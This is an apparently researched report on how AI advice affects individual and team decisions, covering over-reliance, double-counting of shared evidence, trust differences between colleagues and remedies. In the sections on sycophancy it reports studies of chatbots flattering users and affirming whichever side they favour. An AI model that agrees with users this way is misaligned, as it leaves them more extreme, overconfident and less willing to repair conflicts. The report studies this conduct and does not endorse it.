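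Expertise matters in a similar way, because a group has little to pool if none of its members can recognise a bad prediction. A quiz player who knows that nitrogen is element seven can check an AI's arithmetic at once. The online workers who judged defendants had practised on eight cases, and individuals were right only 55 percent of the time even with the software's help.

The timing of the advice may also explain some of the difference. In the puzzle and quiz studies, people committed themselves before they saw the advice, which preserved some of the independence that the voting example depends on. In a small comparison within the puzzle study, groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's answer gave up fewer correct answers than groups that saw it first. But the groups that talked first also rejected more good advice and were less accurate. Similarly, the quiz teams missed good suggestions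 more often than they followed bad ones.

No study varied all these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The crew experiment is a reason not to rely on expertise or discussion alone, because anyone who looked at the gauges could have seen the fault, and a group can't discuss an error until someone notices it.

### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

Even when a group does talk, agreement can make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose a manager learns that the machine and all three people from the voting example gave the same answer. A manager who thinks these are four independent opinions will expect the answer to be right 98 percent of the time. But if each person followed the machine on half the questions, it will be right only 90 percent of the time. If all three people always follow the machine, their agreement adds no evidence, and the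 answer is right 80 percent of the time.

When one of the two AIs repeated a quiz team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5 percent. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias and found that highly skilled teams were particularly prone to it. When people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AIs' confidence scores was hardly better than guessing.

Keeping the answer may still have been reasonable. When one AI agrees with a team and another disagrees, two of the three opinions favour the team's answer. If all three are equally reliable and independent, the team should keep its answer. The 64.5 percent covers only cases where the majority was wrong, so it leaves out those where an AI's support correctly reassured the team. But the AIs may not have been independent of each other, because their builders drew on a small set of underlying models. Two agents with different names could have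 made the same mistake for the same reason.

Someone working alone can face this problem too, because people now often ask several AIs the same question. Tsuchiya and Baba (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. They answered first, read each AI's prediction and explanation, and then answered again. Each AI was right on exactly 70 percent of the test cases.

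People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further gain. If the AIs had been independent, five should have helped more, because a majority of five would have been right 84 percent of the time and a majority of three 78 percent. But all the AIs were decision trees (chains of yes-or-no rules) from the same collection, trained on the same 500 cases. Their errors probably overlapped, although the researchers chose trees whose predictions varied. People may also have found five explanations too much to weigh.

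The level of agreement among the AIs affected people as much as the number of AIs. When most or all of them agreed, people over-relied on them. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, which is one reason to consider having an AI argue the opposing case. Wide disagreement confused people and made their reliance less appropriate. Giving the AIs a more human style did not increase conformity on average, which suggests people responded more to the apparent weight of evidence than to social pressure.

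Some extra reliance on a unanimous panel is justified. If three AIs are each right 70 percent of the time and make errors independently, their unanimous answer is right 93 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right 70 percent of the time. A user who sees only three matching answers cannot tell which case applies. Learning that the AIs share their training data would be more informative than a fourth answer.

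### When the person and the machine see the same evidence

A machine and the person it advises can also rely on the same evidence. Suppose the odds that a patient has cancer are even, and a shadow on a scan triples them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. The radiologist notices the shadow, and the software flags the patient because of it. A radiologist who treats the software's warning as new evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 1, or 90 percent, an error researchers call *correlation neglect*.

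One of the chatroom participants in the reoffending study may have made this mistake. They cited both the lack of prior charges and the software's prediction as reasons to think a defendant would not reoffend, but the prediction presumably already reflected the lack of prior charges.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models when such double counting does harm. It starts from the principle that useful information cannot make a perfectly rational decision-maker worse off on average. If an informative AI makes someone's decisions worse, the person must be combining its advice badly with what they already know.

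The group developed the model further and tested it on data in Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. A person and an AI each see some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Each clue shifts the logarithm of the odds up or down, so independent evidence can simply be added. A person who ignores the overlap adds the two totals:

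combined evidence = person's evidence + β × AI's evidence

β is the weight the person gives to the AI's advice, and it equals 1 for someone who neither discounts nor inflates that advice. For such a person, the advice does harm when more than half of the AI's clues are already familiar (λ > 0.5) and its total evidence is less than 2λ − 1 times the person's own. With an overlap of 90 percent, the AI therefore needs at least 80 percent as much evidence as the person before its advice helps. Below that level, the harm from counting the shared clues twice outweighs the benefit of the AI's new ones.

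In the model, more trust is also not always better, even when the AI is informative, because people count the clues they share with it twice. Giving the AI less weight reduces this double counting. That protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they already know, but it hurts their decisions more as the AI improves. If people never learn to allow for the overlap, a strong enough AI will do better alone than with their help.

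Double counting only modestly reduces a single decision-maker's accuracy. By the model's formula, someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone and gives the AI full weight drops to about 69 percent in the worst case. The error in confidence can be much larger, as in the radiologist's jump from 75 to 90 percent. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's account of the study, gives the example of a radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as verification of an incorrect diagnosis. That radiologist may not order the test that would have revealed the mistake.

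The data offer little evidence that double counting is a serious problem in practice. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers from 315 online workers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. After answering, the workers saw a response from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, and their accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. They gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that a rational person would have, and the results showed that they did not ignore overlap completely. How well they allowed for it remains unclear because the overlap was only about 20 percent in mathematics, 4 percent in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning.

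These workers therefore lost more by ignoring good advice than by counting it twice. With GPT-4o they were right 85.1 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent for the model alone. The workers followed GPT-4o in 70 percent of disagreements, and a simulated rule that followed it in 92 percent raised accuracy by 2.6 points. The same approach lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with the weaker model, probably because the workers could read the model's reasoning and reject some bad answers, while the rule could not.

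Overlap is likely to be much higher within a team. The workers brought their own knowledge to each question and saw the AI's response only afterwards, whereas colleagues often work from the same files and increasingly read the same AI's summary of them before they meet. Kong and colleagues model only one person and one AI, but the same arithmetic applies when colleagues count one another's opinions as separate evidence. If Ana and Ben both read the agent's analysis before they discuss the shop, Ben's agreement gives Ana little reason to be more confident that the agent is right. His agreement would be much stronger evidence if he had reached the same conclusion before reading the analysis.

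## How machine advice can widen or hide disagreement within a team

Ana and Ben can disagree more after reading the same analysis if one believes the agent and the other ignores it. They can also accept its recommendation for incompatible reasons and discover this only when they act on it.

Research on AI advice seldom examines what happens between colleagues. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on human-AI teams, found that 19 of 25 studies of AI advisers mainly used terms that describe individuals, such as one person's trust. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from studies of individuals, and applying it to teams is partly inference.

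### Unequal trust in the same machine

Suppose Ben puts the chance that the shop will lose money next year at 40 percent, and Ana puts it at 60. The agent's estimate is 80. Ben doubts the agent and moves a tenth of the way towards its figure, to 44. Ana trusts it and moves seven-tenths of the way, to 74. The advice has widened the gap between them from 20 points to 30.

The result depends on the weight each of them gives to the advice:

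| Ben's weight | Ana's weight | Ben's new estimate | Ana's new estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 44 | 74 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 68 | 62 | 6 |

In the third row, the new gap is the old one plus Ana's movement minus Ben's:

20 + 0.7 × (80 − 60) − 0.1 × (80 − 40) = 30

Ben starts twice as far from the agent's figure as Ana, so the gap grows only if Ana gives the advice more than twice the weight he does. The gap cannot grow if the advice falls between their estimates. If the agent's figure had been 50, Ana would have lowered her estimate to 53 and Ben would have raised his to 41.

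Unequal trust in a machine drives two teammates' estimates further apart when the machine's figure is above or below both of theirs and the teammate closer to it trusts it much more than the other does. Amin, Yin and Khanna describe how people tend to trust an AI that agrees with them, so this may happen often.

Advice can widen the gap between two people's estimates without necessarily leading to a worse decision. If the true chance is 80 percent, both Ana and Ben have improved their estimates, Ana more than Ben. Advice can also narrow the gap by moving both people towards the same mistake. If the true chance is 45 percent and both give the advice a weight of 0.5, they end up only 10 points apart, but Ben's error has grown from 5 points to 15 and Ana's from 15 to 25.

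*Trust dispersion* is how much the members of a team differ in their trust in the same machine. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush (2023), in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that researchers should measure it as well as the team's average trust. For example, if the members of one team rate their trust in a machine at 4, 4 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and the members of another rate theirs at 1, 4 and 7, both teams average 4, but the second is more likely to argue about whether to accept a recommendation.

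Nols and colleagues predict that wide differences in how much team members trust a machine make consensus harder to reach and can lead to conflict and poorer decisions. They offer a theory without data of their own, and the evidence they cite comes from human teams, which performed worse when members' levels of trust differed widely. This may not carry over to machines, because someone who distrusts a colleague may withhold information, while someone who distrusts a machine may just check its figures, which could help the team.

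They also expect dispersion to do less harm, and possibly some good, in teams with *psychological safety*, where members believe that colleagues will not embarrass or punish them for speaking up. In such a team, Ben could explain why he doubts the agent, and Ana could learn about the roadworks.

Ben may find that harder if the people who trust the machine outrank him. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI. If that holds within teams, the sceptics will often be junior members, who may have more to lose by objecting.

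### How trust and distrust spread

Team members also learn about a machine from one another. Duan and colleagues tested this with 40 people on simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Two teams, each with two people and an AI, worked together on a mission. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their opinion of the AI by working with it, while word of mouth mattered more between teams, especially when it was negative.

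With four people to each pair of teams, the experiment had only about ten independent pairs, so its finer distinctions are tentative.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. Suppose a crew doesn't know whether its machine is right 95 percent or 70 percent of the time. A failure is six times as likely from the worse machine (30 percent against 5), but a success is only about 1.4 times as likely from the better one (95 percent against 70), so it takes about six successes to offset one failure. But a crew may hear about the same failure from three colleagues, count it three times, and stop using a machine that is still better than its own judgment.

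Distrust may spread within a team without bringing everyone to a similar level of trust. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) simulated team members who talked to one another, took turns and learned from their own experience with the automation. The members' trust did not settle at similar levels, and small differences could lead to quite different outcomes. Trust could diverge in a real team if a member who sees an early failure stops using the machine and so never sees it succeed.

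Renata and Lee report that the simulation is consistent with data from human participants. They note that earlier studies, which assumed that trust converges, typically lasted hours or days, while a crew on a deep-space mission would work together for much longer. A simulation can show that lasting divergence is possible, but not how many teams it affects.

### Separate assistants that agree with each user

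Colleagues who consult an AI in separate conversations may get different advice. Chatbots tend to agree with their users too readily or flatter them, which researchers call *sycophancy*. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a chatbot is likely to affirm one user's suggestion that movies are getting longer and another's that they are getting shorter.

Machine advice can push teammates further apart if they share their conclusions but not their reasons. Suppose Ana is 60 percent sure that the shop should close, and Ben is 60 percent sure that it should stay open. Each asks an assistant and gets three new arguments for the side they already favour. If each argument doubles the odds, both become 92 percent sure of their original view. If they then share all six arguments and give them equal weight, the arguments cancel out and both return to 60 percent.

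The effect on individuals has good experimental support. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Much as in the example, a one-sided presentation of facts drove this effect, while flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

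Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased. Ana would therefore probably not think to discount her assistant's arguments, but she might well suspect Ben's assistant of bias.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied disputes between people more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 AI models online forum posts about personal conflicts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

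The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, and others to a less agreeable one. People who talked to the more agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, a difference of 25 percent. They were also 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a similar experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts, the differences were 62 percent for feeling in the right and 28 percent for willingness to repair the relationship.

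The agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, which may explain part of the effect. People still rated its answers higher and trusted it more. The version published in *Science* (2026) covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches similar conclusions.

These comparisons were between two kinds of AI, so they don't show how much an agreeable AI changes people's minds compared with no AI. Part of the difference may come from the other version persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, and did not track whether the conflicts got worse.

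Conversations with a sycophantic chatbot can make people's choices converge, as they did in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Of the experts asked to predict the effect of a chatbot that is sycophantic on average, 82.3 percent did not expect convergence. It possibly occurs because a chatbot can praise every user and still give them all much the same information. If Ana's and Ben's assistants both praise their thinking and then mention the falling sales, the two may end up closer together.

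None of these experiments had teammates consult separate assistants and then make a decision together, so the claim that sycophantic AI causes conflict in teams is an inference. Researchers could test this by pairing people who lean in opposite directions, giving them agreeable or neutral assistants, and recording whether they reach a decision and which facts they share. Colleagues have to face each other afterwards, which could correct some of the overconfidence they develop in private chats, or make it more damaging because neither would understand why the other had become so stubborn.

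### Agreement that hides different problems

Team members can also appear to agree while solving different problems (the representational gap described earlier). A machine's recommendation can hide this gap by giving everyone the same sentence to approve.

In an invented example, an AI agent recommends moving a shop to smaller premises by spring. Ana approves because the rent will fall, and Ben approves because he thinks the town will keep its branch. The minutes record a unanimous decision. In February, a cheaper unit becomes available in a town 12 miles away. Ana wants to sign the lease at once, and Ben thinks she is breaking their agreement. Each has a good case, because they agreed to the move without agreeing on its purpose.

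People could make this mistake without an agent. But if Ana and Ben had drafted the plan themselves, they would probably have had to discuss its purpose. The agent's analysis let them skip that discussion, and if it listed both lower rent and loyal customers as benefits, each could find their own reason to support the plan.

No experiment here follows a team from a machine's recommendation to a later conflict of this kind. The nearest evidence concerns the words that teams use. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) first tested whether people pick up an AI's wording and use it with other people. They instructed ChatGPT to be warm with one group and formal with the other, and had 97 participants use it to answer customer complaints. In an interview afterwards, with no AI present, each remark contained an average of 3.00 words from the AI responses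 the participant had seen and 2.79 from those the other group had seen. The influence was therefore real but slight, at about one extra word in every five remarks.

In the second experiment, twenty teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes working out what put a curse on various treasure chests. A recorded "Puzzle Master", which the researchers presented as an AI, interrupted at fixed intervals. Its hints were either helpful or unhelpful, and its voice either human or robotic. Teams tended to adopt its names for things and to talk about whatever it had just mentioned.

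They did this although they generally distrusted it, and 77 percent of participants did not see it as a member of the team. Shared vocabulary is therefore a poor sign that a team trusts a machine. It is also a poor sign that the team understands the problem in common:

| Puzzle Master | Change in the share of mentions using its terms for the main objects | Members' agreement on strategy |
|---|---|---|
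| Human voice, helpful | +15 points | Similar to the other helpful version |
| Robotic voice, helpful | +6 points | Similar to the other helpful version |
| Human voice, unhelpful | +11 points | Disrupted |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | −1 point | Higher |

Groups with the unhelpful human voice adopted many of its terms but agreed less on strategy. Groups with the unhelpful robotic voice agreed more, although they adopted none of its terms for the main objects. They also seemed the most united, judging by their use of pronouns such as "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that the robotic voice was easier to treat as an outsider, and that resisting it brought the group together.

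Each condition had only five groups, so one unusual group could have affected the pattern. The study also measured agreement with a questionnaire that members filled in themselves. Those who reported poor agreement had evidently noticed it, so their common vocabulary had not hidden the problem from them. That vocabulary could still have hidden the problem from a manager who read only the transcript.

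Even an AI designed to bring out disagreement can hide it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, the junior could privately send an objection to an AI, which rephrased it and posted it as its own, alongside counterarguments it had generated. This protected the junior from contradicting the seniors openly. But the seniors could not tell that a colleague held the view, and they took the objection less seriously because it seemed to come from a machine.

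A team in that position hears the objection but doesn't realize that its members disagree. If the decision later goes wrong, the senior members may sincerely remember that nobody opposed it.

### Less talk between colleagues

Ana and Ben can find out that they want different things from the move only by talking to each other, and an AI may give them less opportunity to do so. Nia Nixon, Jaeyoon Choi and colleagues studied this in *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes. Students had about 18 minutes in a group chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and 16 had two students and an AI that played the part of a peer.

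The AI talked the most in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in these groups also took up each other's ideas less than students in groups without an AI (their average scores for responding to others were 0.065 and 0.098, respectively). They felt that influence was shared less equally, and there was weaker evidence that they felt less of a sense of belonging. The more the AI talked, the less valued the students felt (*r* = −0.52 across the 16 groups).

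The researchers acknowledge that group size could explain some of this, since students in groups with an AI had only one other student to respond to, while the others had two. But if size were the only difference, each student in the smaller groups would probably have talked more, not less. Adding the AI to groups of three students would be a cleaner test. The AI was also a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A version that spoke only when it had something new to add might not have had the same effect.

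*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found a similar pattern. All-human teams communicated more often and for longer than teams with an AI, in which the AI did the most talking. The difference was larger when the task was harder. The researchers suggest that reduced communication may have contributed to the mixed teams' poorer performance, though they did not vary communication separately from the presence of the AI.

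In the rescue experiment, the students' loss of contact appeared from the start and did not grow during the eighteen-minute session, which was too short to show whether it would last. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked for five weeks with either a "supportive" or a "cognitive" AI agent. Teams with the supportive agent rated their collaboration lower at first and higher by the end, so an experiment that stopped after the first session would have favoured the cognitive agent.

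Outside the laboratory, people may consult an AI and never talk to a colleague. Half of employees say they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, according to *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less*, which cites a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. The figure doesn't measure how often they do this or whether the colleague would have had anything to add.

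*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The experiment randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Most used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants described asking others for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an AI.

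Zhao and colleagues studied everyday life rather than work teams, so their results do not show whether the extra conversations would have improved a decision. Asking a colleague to fix a spreadsheet formula may reveal nothing important, but Ana might have learned about the roadworks while asking Ben for help with something else.

### When AI helps people combine expertise

People may lose less by skipping a conversation with a colleague if the AI can supply what the colleague would have said. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one specialist in research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a working day developing solutions to real problems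 from their own business units.

Without AI, the research specialists tended to propose technical solutions, and the commercial specialists leaned towards commercial ones. With AI, both produced more balanced proposals. Individuals with AI also matched the quality of pairs without it, and people who used AI reported more positive emotions. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can bring the work of different specialists closer together, because it was large and randomised, with experienced staff and real stakes. The best proposals were to go to business unit leaders, and the researchers report that the best ideas were good enough to enter the company's development pipeline.

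The experiment measured proposals, not how well colleagues understood each other. A research specialist could submit a balanced proposal because the AI had taught them how customers choose a product, or because it had written the commercial part for them. In the second case, the specialist might still drop the commercial features if the budget were cut. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by cutting the budget after the proposals were finished and asking each specialist separately what to give up.

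The AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with, while human judgment remained useful for choosing among them. A company that sees individuals with AI match pairs without it may be tempted to drop the second person. It would save on generating ideas but lose someone who could object to the choice, perhaps because they knew something about customers or the factory that nobody had written down for the AI.

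## What reduces over-reliance in individuals and in teams

Having a second person on a decision helps little if that person reads the machine's answer first and adopts it. Some remedies therefore change when people see the advice. Others change what people know about the machine, what they are accountable for, how a group discusses the advice, or what rules an organisation sets. Most have a drawback, because people who become warier of a machine also tend to reject more of its good advice. A test that uses only wrong advice cannot measure this effect.

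### Judging before seeing the advice

People who record their own answer before seeing a machine's answer have to look at the evidence, and can then compare the two. A randomised trial published in September 2026 tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. Six of the recommendations matched experts' answers and six were misleading.

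People who judged the case before seeing the advice had nearly double the odds of getting both the plan and the reason right when the advice was misleading (odds ratio 1.91, 95 percent confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). They did slightly worse when the advice was correct (0.82, 0.60 to 1.13), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

To illustrate these ratios, suppose that people who see the advice first are right 40 percent of the time when it is misleading and 80 percent of the time when it is correct. Making their own judgment first would raise their accuracy to 56 percent when the advice is misleading and lower it to 77 percent when it is correct. Overall accuracy would then improve only if more than about one in six recommendations were misleading. Half were misleading in the trial, but a good machine gives misleading advice far less often.

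*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice with a more accurate machine. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the rest. They pressed the key only 27 percent of the time. Having to ask made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It made people slightly worse on pairs the AI got right, and their small improvement on pairs it got wrong could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also increase under-reliance.

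Another of their experiments does not fit that conclusion well. For some pairs, 86 people first decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The figures below follow from the researchers' breakdown of the decisions:

| Correct final decisions | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Pairs the AI got right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
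| Pairs the AI got wrong | 71.7% | 62.4% |

People who decided first made better use of the AI's correct answers, but their final answers also matched more of its mistakes. On 26 percent of the pairs that the AI got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. On the others, learning that the AI disagreed led them to drop a correct answer 16 percent of the time. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time. The difference in overall accuracy was not significant, and each person saw only three pairs per condition that the AI got wrong.

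Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore doesn't reliably reduce over-reliance. It worked for the teachers, whose AI was often wrong and whose task required a reason as well as an answer. It had much less effect when the AI was accurate and the task was a quick yes-or-no decision.

### Separate judgments and a second person

A person who judges first must still decide whether to switch to the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that removes that decision. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they differ, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

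In the earlier worked example, a person who is right 70 percent of the time and a machine that is right 80 percent of the time are both right on 56 of 100 questions and disagree on 38. A second person who is also right 70 percent of the time would settle about 27 of those disagreements correctly, for a total of 83 right answers. Always following the machine gives 80, and a person who responds to advice as people did in the ten datasets gets about 75.

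Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure with those datasets, using answers that people had given without advice. It was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But the gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right:

| | Ordinary advice | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answer prevails in a disagreement | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong AI answer fails in a disagreement | 80% | 47% |

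The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The cases that misled the AI often misled the second person too. The procedure therefore mainly reduces under-reliance, and it lets more of the AI's errors through. At these rates, if all mistakes are equally serious, it is better than ordinary advice when the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. A hospital that worries most about the rare tumour its software misses might prefer ordinary advice.

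The procedure also requires a second person to break ties in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. It beat ordinary advice by 6 to 17 points when the tie-breakers came from the most accurate third of participants, but did 1 to 3 points worse when they came from the least accurate third. A second AI would be cheaper, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, as the AIs in a panel often do.

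Nobody in the simulation knew that they were breaking a tie. A junior doctor who knows that the consultant and the software disagree may be tempted to side with the consultant, so an organisation that adopts the procedure should hide the earlier answers from whoever breaks the tie.

### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to a machine's advice, hoping people will notice when its reasoning is poor. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025. They concluded that explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI without making their decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced users.

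Kokje and colleagues describe similarly mixed results. Explanations improved performance in some studies, had no effect in others, and increased over-reliance in others. One reason is that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. An explanation helps most when it makes the answer quick to verify, as a path drawn through a maze does. A list of the factors behind a loan decision doesn't do that, because the loan officer still has to work out whether the factors justify the decision.

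Kokje and colleagues also tested a score for how similar two faces were, in place of an explanation. The AI gave 77 people its verdict on each pair of faces, and they could ask for the score on half the pairs. They asked for it 13 percent of the time, apparently when they doubted the verdict, and were then less likely to follow the AI. This made them less accurate on pairs the AI got right. They may have done better on pairs it got wrong, but there were too few of these to tell. The score seems to have given people a reason to act on their doubts without helping them tell whether the doubts were justified.

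Experts may not gain much from explanations either. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer no more accurately when advice came with an explanation than when it didn't.

### Briefings on what the machine does badly

Unlike an explanation of a single recommendation, a briefing tells people in advance where the machine tends to fail, so they can save their scrutiny for those cases. The Mars-landing experiments provide related evidence, since people who could see the conditions in which the computer failed resisted more of its bad advice.

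*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested briefings with 60 people who each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an AI. Each person and the AI had to identify targets together, some of which could shoot at them. A third of the participants read a six-page document about how the AI made decisions and what it did well and badly. Another third had a practice round with the AI, and the rest learned only how to give it commands.

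Both kinds of preparation changed people's tactics. The AI's aircraft could survive more damage, and prepared participants were quicker to give it the dangerous work. But average scores were almost the same: 1,287 points with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. Prepared participants answered slightly more questions about the AI's behaviour correctly (about 1.8 out of 3, against 1.5), but this difference was not significant.

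Eight of the document's 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the formulas behind the AI's decisions too complex to be useful. Readers also tended to avoid risk by leaving all the dangerous work to the AI, which kept them from the highest scores. People who had practised with the AI were more willing to let it work on its own.

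The AI in this game carried out tasks and gave no advice, so the study measured coordination rather than over-reliance. The results still suggest that a short account of what a machine does well and badly is more useful than a technical description, and that people need practice to apply it.

Warnings during use are another option, but people can ignore them. CSET describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 after investigators linked its driver-assistance system to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. A software update made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with no training, and drivers could opt out of some safety features. Four months later, the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation into whether the update was adequate.

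### Accountability

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to check a machine's recommendations. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a simulated flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who did not. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit. An organisation that holds staff accountable for how many cases they close may therefore get faster work but no better checking.

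Accountability helped professionals less. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in an experiment did not significantly change their performance, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. Pilots answer for their decisions every day, so an interview with an experimenter may have added little. The pilots who felt most accountable may also have checked more because they were more careful to begin with, not because they felt accountable.

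Accountability can also encourage deference. A judge who overrides a risk score and turns out to be wrong may face harder questions than one who followed it. Accountability reduces over-reliance only if people have to explain how they checked the advice, including when they accepted it.

### Practice with failures

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, studied 24 people who supervised a simulated process with the help of an automated aid. During training, some experienced rare failures of the aid, while others only heard that failures were possible. Those who had experienced failures later checked more of the relevant readings before they accepted a diagnosis.

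That is good evidence that such training reduces complacency, but weaker evidence that it prevents commission errors, which are too rare for a sample of 24 people to show much of a difference. People can also look at a contrary reading and discount it, which more checking does not solve.

The training has to include the kinds of failure people need to catch. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had often seen their satellite receiver fail noisily, which did not prepare them for a silent failure. The effect of training may also fade. In the experiment with hidden defects in code, people seemed to check less carefully after a single task in which the agent worked correctly, so an organisation may need to repeat the exercise. Too many staged failures could cause the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. Trainers can limit this by also telling people how often the real machine fails.

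In the experiment with two-person crews, training about automation bias itself reduced only commission errors. People who remember the training can apply it when a recommendation appears, but nothing prompts them to apply it when the machine gives no recommendation.

### An AI that argues the opposing case

Groups have long asked one member to play devil's advocate by arguing against the prevailing view. The role can be unpleasant, and colleagues may not take an objection seriously if they know the speaker doesn't believe it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model, GPT-3.5.

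The researchers formed 120 online groups of two or three people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Members first answered alone, then saw a prediction from a separate AI and discussed the case. Each group's decision was the majority of its members' final answers. The researchers had deliberately trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. Its predictions were correct for 37.5 percent of the selected defendants who fit that description and 62.5 percent of the others.

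The language model played devil's advocate, arguing either against the AI's prediction or against the view most members held at first. In some groups it only posted three objections at the start, and in others it replied to members throughout the discussion. A fifth set of groups had no devil's advocate.

Of the four designs, only the one that argued against the AI throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (*p* = 0.047), or roughly 7 percentage points for a group that is right 60 percent of the time. None of the designs significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong predictions.

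The gain could be due to chance. The researchers compared four designs with the control groups on three outcomes, making 12 comparisons. If none of the designs had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still be significant about 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.95¹²).

The improvement also came mainly from the kinds of defendants in the AI's training data. This may be because the language model was given the AI's prediction but not details of how the researchers had trained the AI. It could argue that the prediction might be wrong, but it had no information about whether the AI was particularly unreliable for that defendant. A devil's advocate with that information might do better. A newer model might too, since GPT-3.5 sometimes kept repeating an argument, which led some members to ignore it.

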